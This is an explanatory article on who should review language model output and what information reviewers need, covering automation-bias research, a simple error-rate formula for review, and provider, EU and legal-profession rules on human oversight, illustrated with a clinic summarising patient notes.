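# Who should use language model output, and what they need to judge it

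## The two decisions a deployer makes

A language model responds to an input with text or code, which technical documents often call a completion. The deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, has to decide who reads this output and what those readers have available when they judge it.

Suppose a clinic uses a model to condense eleven pages of doctors' notes, from one patient's four years of visits, into half a page. The clinic first has to decide whether the summary is for the doctor who wrote the notes, a locum who has never met the patient, a billing clerk or the patient. Then it has to decide whether that reader also sees the notes. It could show them beside the summary, with each sentence linked to the passage it summarises, keep them in a separate system with its own password, or give the reader only the summary.

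Each of these decisions is hard to make well without the other. Suppose the summary leaves out a penicillin allergy. The doctor who wrote the notes may remember it. The locum has no memory of the case and can't tell from a fluent half page that a line is missing, so will find the mistake only by going to the notes. The patient very likely knows about the allergy but could not tell whether the kidney results are right, even with the eleven pages of clinical shorthand.

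A reviewer is a person who must accept, change or reject output before anyone uses it. An arrangement has a human in the loop if nothing takes effect without the reviewer's approval. The end user is whoever acts on the output or receives the service, so the locum is both reviewer and end user. Supporting information is anything besides the output that a reader is given to judge it. The locum has the notes. Other readers might have retrieved source passages or a model's own explanation, two aids that *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared.

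*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed systems in 26 domains and found that 74% relied primarily on human evaluation. There is much less agreement on how to arrange that evaluation. Some people want a qualified person to review every output. Others would let anyone use the output and give them the means to check it, or would make the institution responsible for checking instead of the individual reader. Still others would remove the reviewer wherever review adds more errors than it removes.

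### How the question reached deployers

At first, the companies that sell access to models asked developers who would use their applications. When OpenAI opened its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models, in 2020, every application had to pass a review before going live. The review included the question "Who are the end users of your application?" OpenAI listed keeping a human in the loop and restricting which end users had access as constraints that could make an application safer. Its *Pre-Launch Review Request*, a form it has since retired, asked developers to describe their users and their safeguards, such as humans in the loop and a notice that the content is AI-generated. Cohere's *Usage Guidelines* likewise required developers to get approval for each use of its models. Developers also had to link their users to the model card, a document describing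 a model and its limits, and could not feed output into larger systems that influence decisions or policies without a human in the loop.

In June 2022 the two companies and a third provider, AI21 Labs, issued joint recommendations, published as OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). Anthropic, Google and Microsoft added statements of support. Most of the text concerns misuse, bias and the treatment of workers, but two recommendations are relevant to people who read model output. The first is that providers should document known weaknesses, such as a tendency to write insecure code, and safety practices for the particular use. The second is that their guidelines should name the domains where using a model requires extra scrutiny. The three companies did not say who should provide it. They called the principles preliminary and expected them to change significantly.

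In autumn 2022, OpenAI handed most of the decision to developers. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), from October they no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application, and from November they no longer had to register it. Some binding rules remain, including a ban on automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review, but for everything else deployers have advice rather than rules.

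The advice on human review has stayed fairly stable. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that a human review outputs before use wherever possible, especially in high-stakes domains and for code. It says the reviewer should know the system's limitations and have access to any information needed to verify the output. For example, someone reviewing summaries of notes should have easy access to the original notes. Microsoft similarly calls its summarisation feature unsuitable where accurate, up-to-date facts are crucial, unless the customer has human reviewers.

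For the clinic, OpenAI's guidance is clear that the reader should see the notes but vague about who the reader should be, requiring only an informed human. It also assumes that a person who can check will do so, and do it well.

### What automation research had already found

Long before language models existed, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had found reasons to doubt that people can reliably monitor automated systems. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants and flight decks, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the result. Citing vigilance experiments, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention on a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write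 down numbers without noticing what they are.

Her other, more fundamental objection was that a plant installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator would need to know what correct behaviour looks like at every moment, but when the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

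Only some of this applies to the clinic. A doctor checking a summary doesn't have to keep up with a dial in real time; she can stop, open the notes and take as long as she likes, if the clinic gives her the time. The half-hour limit concerns watching for rare signals and shouldn't be applied to reading. But the doctor still has to check a system that the deployer bought for being better or faster than she is. In an early argument for supporting information, Bainbridge suggested that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods, and at a rate, that the person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient.

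In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described three ways in which the use of automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it, and they traced much of this to false alarms, which become common when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. If an alarm detects 99% of faults and goes off wrongly in 1% of normal checks, and one check in a thousand involves a fault, it produces about ten false warnings for every true one. An operator who starts ignoring that alarm is acting reasonably. Abuse is automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. A clinic that adds a reviewer to its summariser as an afterthought would be an example of abuse.

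The experiment people cite most readily in this debate, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because an automated aid failed to announce it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Eighty students performed a simulated flight task: they kept a marker on a moving target, pressed buttons as they passed points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. The researchers told this half that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was not. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

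Skitka, in *Automation*, her report to NASA covering the experiment, gives these averages:

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The experiment is famous for the results in the first two rows. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, against 3% for students working alone. They also followed 65% of the aid's wrong directives, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted those directives. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported the result as a warning about cockpit computers. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, unaided participants outperformed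 aided ones, which is true of the events on which the aid failed. Over the whole task, however, the aided students did better by about five events in a hundred. The aid created a new kind of error but was still worth having, at least if every error counts the same, and in a cockpit some errors matter more than others.

A second experiment in Skitka's report tested remedies on 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside each directive on the screen affected either kind of error. Training that explained the two errors and how to avoid them cut the average number of wrong directives followed from 3.84 to 2.59 of six, but did not reduce omissions. The subjects were students, but pilots did no better in one realistic simulator test that Aviation Today described. Virtually all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire message,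 then answered on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

The students followed the aid when it was wrong, even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they guessed that it was right around 82% of the time, when the actual figure was about 94%. This does not fit the explanation that they trusted it too much. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

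Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Trust guides reliance, but workload, self-confidence and effort also affect whether people rely on a system. In their account, trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, failed to intervene while a malfunctioning navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers.

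Lee and See add two further properties that may matter more to a reviewer than calibration. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with differences in capability. Specificity is whether the person trusts particular parts of a system separately or the system as a whole. Suppose the clinic's model copies drug doses almost perfectly but muddles the order of events. A doctor who correctly believes that the summaries are "about 95% right" has well-calibrated trust but doesn't know where to look for errors. If she also knows that the model muddles the order of events, she can skim the doses and spend her two minutes on the chronology.

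### A page of text is harder to judge than an alarm

An alarm signals one condition, which the operator can check on a gauge, while the clinic's half-page summary might contain twenty statements. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language model output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, which older ways of measuring reliance did not have to handle. The error rate also depends on whether statements or summaries are counted. If each of twenty statements independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 18% of summaries contain at least one error, and a vendor could honestly quote either figure.

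The summary also takes more time and effort to check. A reader can check a gauge alarm at a glance, but checking the summary means reading eleven pages of notes, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Unless the clinic finds a quicker way, such as linking each sentence to its source, the reviewer will be tempted to skip the check every time. Omissions are the hardest errors to catch because they leave the reader nothing to look up, whereas an invented drug at least appears by name.

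Unlike a risk score of 0.7, text also has a style, which can mislead readers. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a model can present fabricated content as fluently and confidently as fact, so readers mistake polish for reliability. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) likewise gives fluency and persuasiveness as reasons people accept wrong output. For some requests, such as advice on a career or an ethical choice, there is no agreed standard for calling the output wrong.

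Readers cope with all this by taking shortcuts. In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) apply Bainbridge's argument to systems that write. The worker's job shifts from producing text to evaluating it, often with little context and more output than anyone can properly assess. Programmers in one study they review handled large numbers of code suggestions by scanning for expected keywords and control structures. They warn that physicians using generated medical records may become detached from the patient's history, then spend extra time on the text to make up for what they no longer know. The research on programmers involved early coding assistants, far weaker than the models of late 2026, but it isn't clear that the shortcuts have gone away. In a controlled study cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident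 but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the fault.

### Overreliance and its opposite

Researchers define overreliance in a narrow and a wide sense. The narrow sense is accepting output that is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues also include delegating a task to a system when one should not. The narrow sense is the easier one to count, and it has a mirror image in underreliance, which is rejecting or changing output that is right. Appropriate reliance is what remains:

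| | Reader accepts the output | Reader rejects or changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Output is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

All four cells describe behaviour but not its cause. Alberdi et al. (2009) warned that the word "over-reliance" can mislead people about the cause and so lead them to a remedy that does not work. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite available evidence that it is wrong, is only one possible cause of over-reliance. A locum who has the notes open and still trusts the summary over them shows automation bias. A locum without the notes who accepts the same summary has over-relied just as much, but had no contrary evidence to ignore. Training might help the first locum, but the second needs access to the notes.

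The outcomes in the right-hand column also depend on what the reviewer writes instead. A reviewer who replaces a correct sentence with another correct one wastes some time but does no other harm. One who spots a wrong dose and replaces it with a different wrong dose has rejected bad output without improving it. To know whether review improves output, a deployer has to count the errors in the reviewed output.

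### The arithmetic of review

Three numbers are enough for a first estimate. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong before review. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The false-override rate, *f*, is the share of right outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. After review, the wrong outputs consist of the errors the reviewer missed plus the right outputs the reviewer spoiled:

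error after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

For illustration, suppose the clinic's model gets 10% of summaries wrong, and the clinic's reviewer corrects 40% of those but introduces errors into 2% of the correct ones. Of 1,000 summaries, 100 start out wrong. The reviewer fixes 40 of these, leaving 60, and introduces errors into 18 of the 900 that were right. That makes 78 wrong summaries, so review cuts the error rate from 10% to 7.8%.

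Now the clinic buys a better model, which gets only 2% of summaries wrong, and keeps the same reviewer. Of every 1,000 summaries, 20 start out wrong, and the reviewer fixes eight of them. But the reviewer also spoils 2% of the 980 right ones, or about 20. About 32 summaries end up wrong, so review has raised the error rate from 2% to about 3.2%. The reviewer is no worse than before, but now has fewer wrong summaries to fix and more right ones to spoil.

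Review lowers the error rate only when the errors it removes outnumber the errors it adds:

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*, or equivalently *e* > *f* / (*c* + *f*)

With a catch rate of 40% and a false-override rate of 2%, the threshold is 0.02 / 0.42, or about 4.8%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *f* to *c*, so doubling the catch rate to 80% or halving the false-override rate to 1% lowers it to about 2.4%. A reviewer who never spoils a right output can't make things worse on this measure, however few errors they catch.

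Both of the clinic's decisions enter the formula through *c* and *f*. Choosing a doctor over a clerk should raise *c* and lower *f*. Supplying the notes should do the same, especially for omissions. Experiments would have to show how large these effects are in practice. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) uses a similar formula, multiplying the volume of output by the error probability and by the chance that review fails to detect the error. It has no term for false overrides, so it can't show when review does more harm than good.

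One of the formula's assumptions is that a reviewer who catches an error also corrects it properly, which may not happen. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates using software to flag errors in the American food assistance programme for human reviewers to fix. It assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they are shown, and also tries 60% and 100%. If the clinic's reviewer notices 40% of wrong summaries and repairs 80% of those, the effective catch rate is 32%, and the threshold rises from 4.8% to about 5.9%.

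The formula also treats *c* and *f* as fixed traits of the reviewer, although they depend on the workload. *Flow-by-Flow* accounts for this by requiring, for substantive review, that the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs fit within the reviewers' available time. A clinic with 300 summaries a day at four minutes each needs 20 hours of reviewing. If it has only ten hours of reviewer time, either half the summaries go unread or each gets two minutes, and the catch rate falls in both cases. The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where promotions that cut examiners' hours per application led to less searching, more grants and patents of lower average validity. The error rate may also affect *c*. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring effectively once a system had run acceptably for a long time, in which case a better model would lower *c* as it lowers *e*.

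The error count leaves out time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates a break-even point from time alone. In its example, checking a full draft of a financial statement takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, so checking everything saves time only when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error. The closeness to 4.8% is a coincidence of the chosen numbers. When the experimenters gave this task to an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and told it the true error rate, it checked either everything or nothing in almost every case, switching close to the break-even point. This isn't direct evidence about people, who seldom know the error rate.

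The least realistic assumption is probably that all errors are equally harmful. A missing allergy and a reviewer's mistaken change to the date of a routine visit each count as one wrong summary. If the errors the reviewer catches are on average twenty times as harmful as the ones the reviewer introduces, the threshold drops from 4.8% to about 0.25%, and the clinic should keep reviewing the better model's summaries. If the reviewer's errors are the more harmful ones, such as changing a correct dose, the threshold rises instead.

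## The case for review by a qualified person

For work in which a missed error can do serious harm, many professional bodies, legislators and model providers want a qualified person to review a model's output before it reaches the public. They want someone who can recognise a mistake (competence), has the power to stop it (authority) and will answer for it if it gets through (accountability). Each of these is a separate reason for having a reviewer.

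Competence means knowing what a correct output would look like. A doctor knows that a patient summary with no line about allergies is incomplete, while a billing clerk may not notice the omission. The doctor is also less likely to change a dose that is unusual but right.

A reviewer needs the authority to correct the errors she notices. A nurse's competence is no use if she spots the missing allergy after the software has sent the summary to the hospital, or if she needs a manager's permission to hold it back. A reviewer may also be formally allowed to hold a summary back but discouraged from doing so, for example if the clinic marks reviewers down for every summary they delay.

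Accountability gives the reviewer a reason to do a tedious check properly. In Skitka's flight experiments, students who felt they could off-load responsibility onto the aid made more errors, although that correlation doesn't prove holding people responsible makes them careful. Accountability also gives an injured patient someone to hold responsible, usually a person with insurance and a licence to lose. That benefit remains even if the reviewer never improves an output, so showing that reviewers catch few errors isn't enough to refute this part of the case.

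The person who can spot an error in a language model's output is not always the person with the authority to act on it, or the one accountable for the result. At a clinic, a medical student might notice that a patient summary omits an allergy but have no right to change the record. The practice manager can block the summary but wouldn't notice anything wrong with it. The senior partner answers to the regulator but has never opened a summary. The clinic could list any of them in its paperwork as the human in the loop.

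### Anthropic's rule, from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the most detailed rule of this kind of any provider. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) covered businesses that used its models to give consumers legal, medical or financial advice. A qualified professional in the field had to review the content before consumers received it. The business was responsible for the content's accuracy and had to tell customers that it used Anthropic's services. The policy banned automated decisions about loans, jobs and housing, so it had no review requirement for them.

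In June 2024 Anthropic replaced that ban with conditions. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) listed seven high-risk domains, which included loan approvals, résumé screening, leases, insurance, academic admissions and automatically generated journalism. Businesses could use the models in these domains, but a qualified professional had to review any advice or decision before it became final if it went to consumers or the public or concerned an individual. Anthropic strongly encouraged review in other cases. Its reason, given in *Updating our Usage Policy*, was that such decisions can have significant consequences for individuals and require specialised expertise.

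By 2025 many more companies were using Claude internally and in dealings with other companies. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) clarified that the high-risk requirements applied to consumer-facing output and not to interactions between businesses. The requirements would cover a chatbot that advises tenants on evictions, but not a tool that helps one manufacturer check another's supply contract.

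The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the law firm Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). It lists eleven areas: legal advice, medicine, investment and tax advice, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and decisions on legal status or disputes. Journalism is no longer among them. The test is now whether a recommendation advises or decides about an individual, so it covers an employer who uses Claude to rate its own staff, even though the staff are not customers.

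A qualified person must "meaningfully review" such a recommendation, with authority to change it, before anyone delivers it or acts on it. Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one for the underlying activity. An experienced recruiter with no certificate can review hiring recommendations, but a licensed clinician generally has to review a treatment plan. The person affected must be told clearly that AI was involved, but need not be told which model. If Claude directly controls dangerous equipment and nobody could approve each movement, a qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time, and the machine's safety limits must not depend on the model.

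In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic held the business responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness of the information. Under the 2026 wording, the qualified person "remains responsible" for what is delivered or decided. The business still has its legal duties, and Anthropic can still suspend its account, but a clinic's locum is now explicitly responsible for something the earlier versions assigned to her employer. This seems fair if the clinic gives her the notes and enough time. If it gives her neither, she is accountable for work she can't properly review.

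### OpenAI's rule on licensed advice

OpenAI's policy of 20 November 2026 bans building or offering tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". It also forbids anyone from implying that the AI holds professional credentials. The previous year's wording, quoted in the law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, prohibited the "provision" of such advice. The new wording makes it clearer that the duty falls on people who build or offer a tool, not on a tenant who asks about her own lease.

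A licence is easier to verify than Anthropic's "training or experience", but OpenAI requires only that a licensed professional be involved in medical advice, not that they review it. A doctor who helped write the instructions for a medical chatbot but never read its answers has arguably been involved. OpenAI does require human review for high-stakes actions, such as deciding an insurance claim, but it sets no qualification for the reviewer, who may not have to know anything about insurance. OpenAI's general terms also require users to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, with human review "as appropriate". Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* treats the licensed-advice clause as a way of shifting liability to users.

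### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes legal duties on both the provider that develops a high-risk system and the deployer that uses it. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. A system can also be high-risk because it is, or is part of, a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device.

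Article 14 concerns design. Providers must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article names
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
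- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. It must also follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor how the system operates. If an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that it is using the system.

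This is less than having a human in the loop, because an overseer must be able to override any output but need not approve each one before it takes effect. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed against a watchlist, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. That rule has its own exceptions for policing and border control. Of the three grounds, Article 26 requires only competence and authority of the overseer personally. Accountability under the Act stays with the deployer, whereas Anthropic's newest wording assigns it to the overseer.

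No deployer has to comply with Article 26 yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force a week earlier and postponed them. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. In the introductory recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators attribute the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessing conformity, which had made compliance more burdensome than they expected. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the new dates are fixed, whereas the Commission had proposed tying them to the readiness of the standards.

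Some systems may be exempt for much longer. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an Annex III system already on the EU market before December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A private employer that buys a screening tool in November 2027 and never substantially modifies it might therefore never have to appoint a competent overseer under the Act. The clinic's summariser is probably not on the Annex III list, but if its maker sells it as an aid to diagnosis, it may count as a medical device, and the 2028 date would then apply.

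The same regulation weakened the one duty on staff competence that already applied. Since February 2025, Article 4 had required providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 8 that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. A&O Shearman call the new duty an obligation of means, which requires an effort rather than a result. The clinic could probably meet it by running a course on AI errors, whether or not the locum learned anything. Until December 2027, this duty is the closest thing in the Act to a general rule on reviewers' competence.

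### What the American Bar Association asks of lawyers

Professional bodies approach the question differently because their members are already licensed and answer for their work. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) applies the association's existing model rules of conduct to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but nearly every American state bases its binding rules on those model rules.

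The duty of competence requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what the language model tool they use can and cannot do, though they don't have to become experts in the technology. Relying on its output without an appropriate degree of independent verification could breach that duty, and lawyers remain fully responsible for the work however much they review it. Before submitting anything to a court, they must check the analysis and citations and correct any errors. Some lawyers have been sanctioned for failing to do this. Lawyers also can't let the tool advise a client or negotiate a claim on its own.

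Under the opinion, managing lawyers must also set clear policies on the use of these tools, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts, including training, to see that lawyers and other staff follow them. A lawyer who charges by the hour may bill for the time she spends reviewing a draft, but not for the hours the tool saved her. Disclosure is more conditional than under Anthropic's policy. A lawyer doesn't have to mention every use of AI, but she should consult the client if the output will influence a significant decision in the case.

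The association says that the appropriate amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, so brainstorming needs less verification than a legal argument. In one of its examples, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts. She does not necessarily have to read them all, provided she has already tested the tool by comparing its summaries of a smaller subset with the contracts and found them accurate.

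One of the best-known rules for qualified review therefore doesn't always require a qualified person to review every output. She may instead test the tool on a sample. That is a sensible use of an expensive reader, but its value depends on the size of the sample, which the opinion leaves to her. If she checked summaries of 50 contracts and the tool's true error rate were nearly 6%, she would still find no mistakes about one time in twenty. At that rate, almost 60 of every 1,000 summaries would be wrong. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether she is looking for the general pattern of a client's leases or for one clause that could stop a merger.

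### What the rules leave undefined

| | Who may review | How much checking | What the reviewer must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Someone with training or experience in the field, licensed where the law requires it | "Meaningful" review of each recommendation | Not specified |
| OpenAI, licensed advice | A licensed professional | "Appropriate involvement" | Not specified |
| EU AI Act | People with competence, training and authority | Oversight in proportion to the risk | Information about the system |
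| American Bar Association | A lawyer who reasonably understands the tool | Depends on the tool and the task | Not specified |

"Qualified" could refer to at least three kinds of knowledge: of the field, of the case, and of the ways this particular model tends to fail. Licences certify only knowledge of the field. The locum is a fully licensed doctor and would easily meet Anthropic's definition, yet she has never met the patient and may not know that the model mixes up the order of events. The American Bar Association and the AI Act do call for some knowledge of the system. None of the four specifies whether a dermatologist is qualified to check a summary of someone's heart treatment. Experiments can test how far expertise protects a reader in practice.

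These rules also leave open how much checking is required. If the locum spends two minutes on a summary that needs four, it isn't clear whether her review was meaningful. There are good reasons not to set a number of minutes in a rule that has to cover both tax returns and tenancy applications, but a rule could require a result instead, such as a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. None of these rules does, so a clinic can comply without finding out whether its reviewers catch any errors.

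The gap over what the reviewer sees is probably the most serious, because it can defeat all three grounds for review at once. The locum could have the half-page summary, full power to reject it and personal responsibility for the result, but no access to the notes. She would then meet a literal reading of Anthropic's definition of a qualified person and still have no way to discover the allergy. A review without the source is arguably not meaningful, and a careful deployer would read the rule that way, but the policy doesn't settle the point. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the original notes, but only in its general guidance. The AI Act requires instructions for use that describe a system's accuracy and limitations. The locum could learn from these how often summaries omit something, but not what this one omitted.

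### Too few qualified people

Qualified reviewers are expensive, and many places have too few of them for their existing work. The clinic's summaries alone would take up 20 hours of doctors' time a day. Supporters of qualified review reply that they ask for it only where the stakes are high, and the providers' rules contain large exemptions. Anthropic exempts general information, wellness advice, help in understanding a diagnosis that a qualified person has already given, and internal drafting or summarising that is not the final recommendation.

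Anthropic also waives prior review for some decisions that go entirely in the individual's favour, where the law allows. These include paying an insurance claim, approving care that a clinician has ordered and granting a public benefit. A partial payment or an approval with conditions still needs a reviewer. The waiver keeps scarce reviewers for decisions where a mistake would hurt the person concerned, on the assumption that a wrong refusal harms an applicant more than a wrong approval. This is usually true, though someone who receives a benefit by mistake may later have to pay it back.

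The reply is only partly convincing, because some listed uses combine high stakes with high volume. An employer that screens 2,000 applications with Claude needs a qualified person to review the rejections as well as the shortlist. At five minutes per application, this would take one recruiter about 167 hours, or four weeks. The employer might give up the tool instead, or cut each review to a few seconds and still describe it as meaningful.

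The exemptions also depend more on the output's role than on the harm an error could do. The clinic's summary is internal and recommends nothing, so Anthropic's requirement probably doesn't cover it. Yet the locum may rely on it to prescribe penicillin, and this would not break the rule because she is a qualified person making her own decision.

The requirement also doesn't stop patients from consulting a model themselves. Baker Donelson points out that people can still ask OpenAI's models for medical or legal advice. A clinic that builds a tool on one of those models must involve a licensed professional before the tool can tell a patient how to change her medication, but the patient can ask ChatGPT the same question at home. Supporters can answer that advice from a clinic carries the clinic's authority, so a patient will reasonably assume a doctor stands behind it. That justifies a stricter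 rule for the clinic, but the patient at home still has no reviewer and must judge the answer with whatever information she has.

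## The case for open access with information to judge by

A patient who asks a chatbot about her medication at home reads the answer whether or not a professional has approved it. Supporters of open access think deployers should accept this and focus less on who reads a model's output than on what information comes with it. They believe most people can use output well if they can check it. A clinic that followed this advice would let a patient read a model's summary of her notes, with the notes beside it and each sentence linked to its source passage.

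New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE) partly supports this approach. Its *Use and outputs* advises businesses to ask a model for its sources so that they can verify what it produces, and accepts that low-risk output, such as a film suggestion, might need no human check. It says a person should always be involved in big decisions about money, health or the law. Open access is controversial mainly because its supporters would extend it to these subjects too.

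### People with no professional to ask

A rule that a professional must review advice helps only people who can get a professional. AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026) reports that half of the British advice services that answered a 2026 member survey had turned clients away in the past year for lack of capacity. In its poll of the public, 35% of adults had used an AI tool for help with a problem such as money, benefits, housing or the law. In a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults, 27% of recent users of AI health information said they used it because they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% because they could not, according to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026). About four in ten wanted help outside office hours, according to AP's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026).

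For someone who can't afford a doctor, the alternative to a language model's unreviewed answer is often a web search, a relative's opinion or nothing. The answer has to be better than those alternatives, but it doesn't have to be better than a doctor's. It could still be worse than no answer. If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that she has thirty days to contest an eviction, she may miss a ten-day deadline that she would otherwise have asked somebody about.

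AP cites a survey in which about eight in ten American adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year. The argument for giving access to people who lack a professional therefore applies to a minority of users, though probably the ones with the fewest alternatives. In a later survey, 44% of adults were not confident that they could tell true from false health information produced by AI, according to TechTarget's *KFF*. That is a reason to give readers better ways to check, but also a reason to doubt that they would succeed.

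A New York bill, S7263, takes the opposite approach. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, deployers would be liable for damages if a chatbot gave substantive advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it, even if they had told users that the chatbot isn't human. A New York State Bar Association committee supports the bill in *AI No. 1 Memo in Support S7263 A6545* (2026), citing chatbots' growing ability to give detailed, professional-style advice. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *New York's Wrong State of Mind for AI* (2026) objects that the bill would cut people off from information they could not otherwise get. The bill's effect on users would depend partly on how deployers responded. If they hired professionals to review the advice, users would get better answers, but if they blocked the questions,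 people who can't afford professional advice would lose the most.

### What the end user knows

The end user often knows facts about the case that no reviewer does. This happens with *AI scribes*, programs that draft a clinical note from a consultation. *One note in three* (2026), a census of errors by three such products, advises doctors on what to look for before they sign. Some notes record an examination that could not have happened during the consultation, and others record a test or prescription as delivered when the doctor only proposed it. If a note says the patient's lungs were clear, she knows whether anyone listened to her chest, while a reviewer who wasn't in the room has only the note to go by.

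The patient can also find mistakes in the original notes, which a reviewer who compares the summary with those notes will miss. Because she knows her own history but not medicine, this is a good argument for adding her as a reader and a weaker one for removing the doctor.

### Checking as a choice

End users may not check the output even when they have the information to do so. Bainbridge and Skitka gave reasons for pessimism, and later experiments often found that people accepted wrong suggestions even when an explanation came with them. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this weakness is avoidable. In their account, a person given a suggestion can do the task herself, verify the suggestion or accept it unchecked. She weighs, not always consciously, the effort of each option against what she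 gains from being right. If verifying takes about as much work as doing the task, she will often accept the suggestion unchecked. Anything that makes verification easier, or a correct answer more valuable, should therefore reduce overreliance.

Five studies tested this account with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the route to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

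| Change | Effect on accepting wrong suggestions |
|---|---|
| Highlighting the route in a small or medium maze | No clear effect |
| Highlighting the route in a large maze | Reduced it |
| Writing the route out ("left, up, right") instead of highlighting it | Increased it |
| Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct maze | Reduced it |

The highlighted route helped when the maze was hard to solve but the line was easy to follow. People given the same route in writing did no better than people given no explanation. In another version, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit, but only 15 people saw this version. In the last study, participants gave up more pay to get the highlighted route than the written one.

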